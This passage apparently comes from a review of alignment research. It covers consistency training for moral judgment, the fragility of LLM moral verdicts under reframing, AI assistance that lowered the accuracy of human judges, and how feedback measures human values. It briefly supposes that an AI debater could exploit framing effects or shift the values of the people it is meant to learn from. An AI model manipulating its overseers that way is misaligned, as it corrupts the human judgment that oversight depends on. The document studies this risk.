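| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training removed much of one kind of inconsistency, but the model's moral judgment did not improve on the other tests. The model wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". A developer who used consistency in place of an answer key would have thought training had succeeded. The logic program could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not determine which one mattered more, so the model still had to make that decision.

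De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't include a critic to challenge false premises, so their results don't show what debate would have done. An AI judge might also be a poor substitute for a person. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 moral verdicts from four models on everyday conflicts. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdicts withstood superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. A debater that can choose how to tell the story could exploit this.

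AI assistance can make human judges less independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, 800 of them about alignment and values. In one condition, people saw up to three answers from a model, each with a short rationale. On the values items, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 16 percent of the time. Across all subjects, on questions the model got wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7 percent of the time without this help and 20.6 percent with it. The comparison was not a controlled test of the assistance, and the study left out the most contested values questions because all the values items had reference answers.

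*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study human judgment itself, because every stage of alignment training depends on it. The paper lists five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Better information and more time could help with most of these, but would not necessarily settle a dispute between people who understand the facts and still want different things.

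In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and other researchers ask what human feedback measures. Psychologists have found that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer. If adding a clearly worse queue rule changes the manager's choice between two others, that choice is weak evidence of what the manager values. The researchers also ask how talking to AI systems changes people's values. In debate training, the debaters could influence the values they are supposed to learn. If a later survey then found that people agreed with the model, researchers could not tell from that result whether the model had learned their values or changed them.
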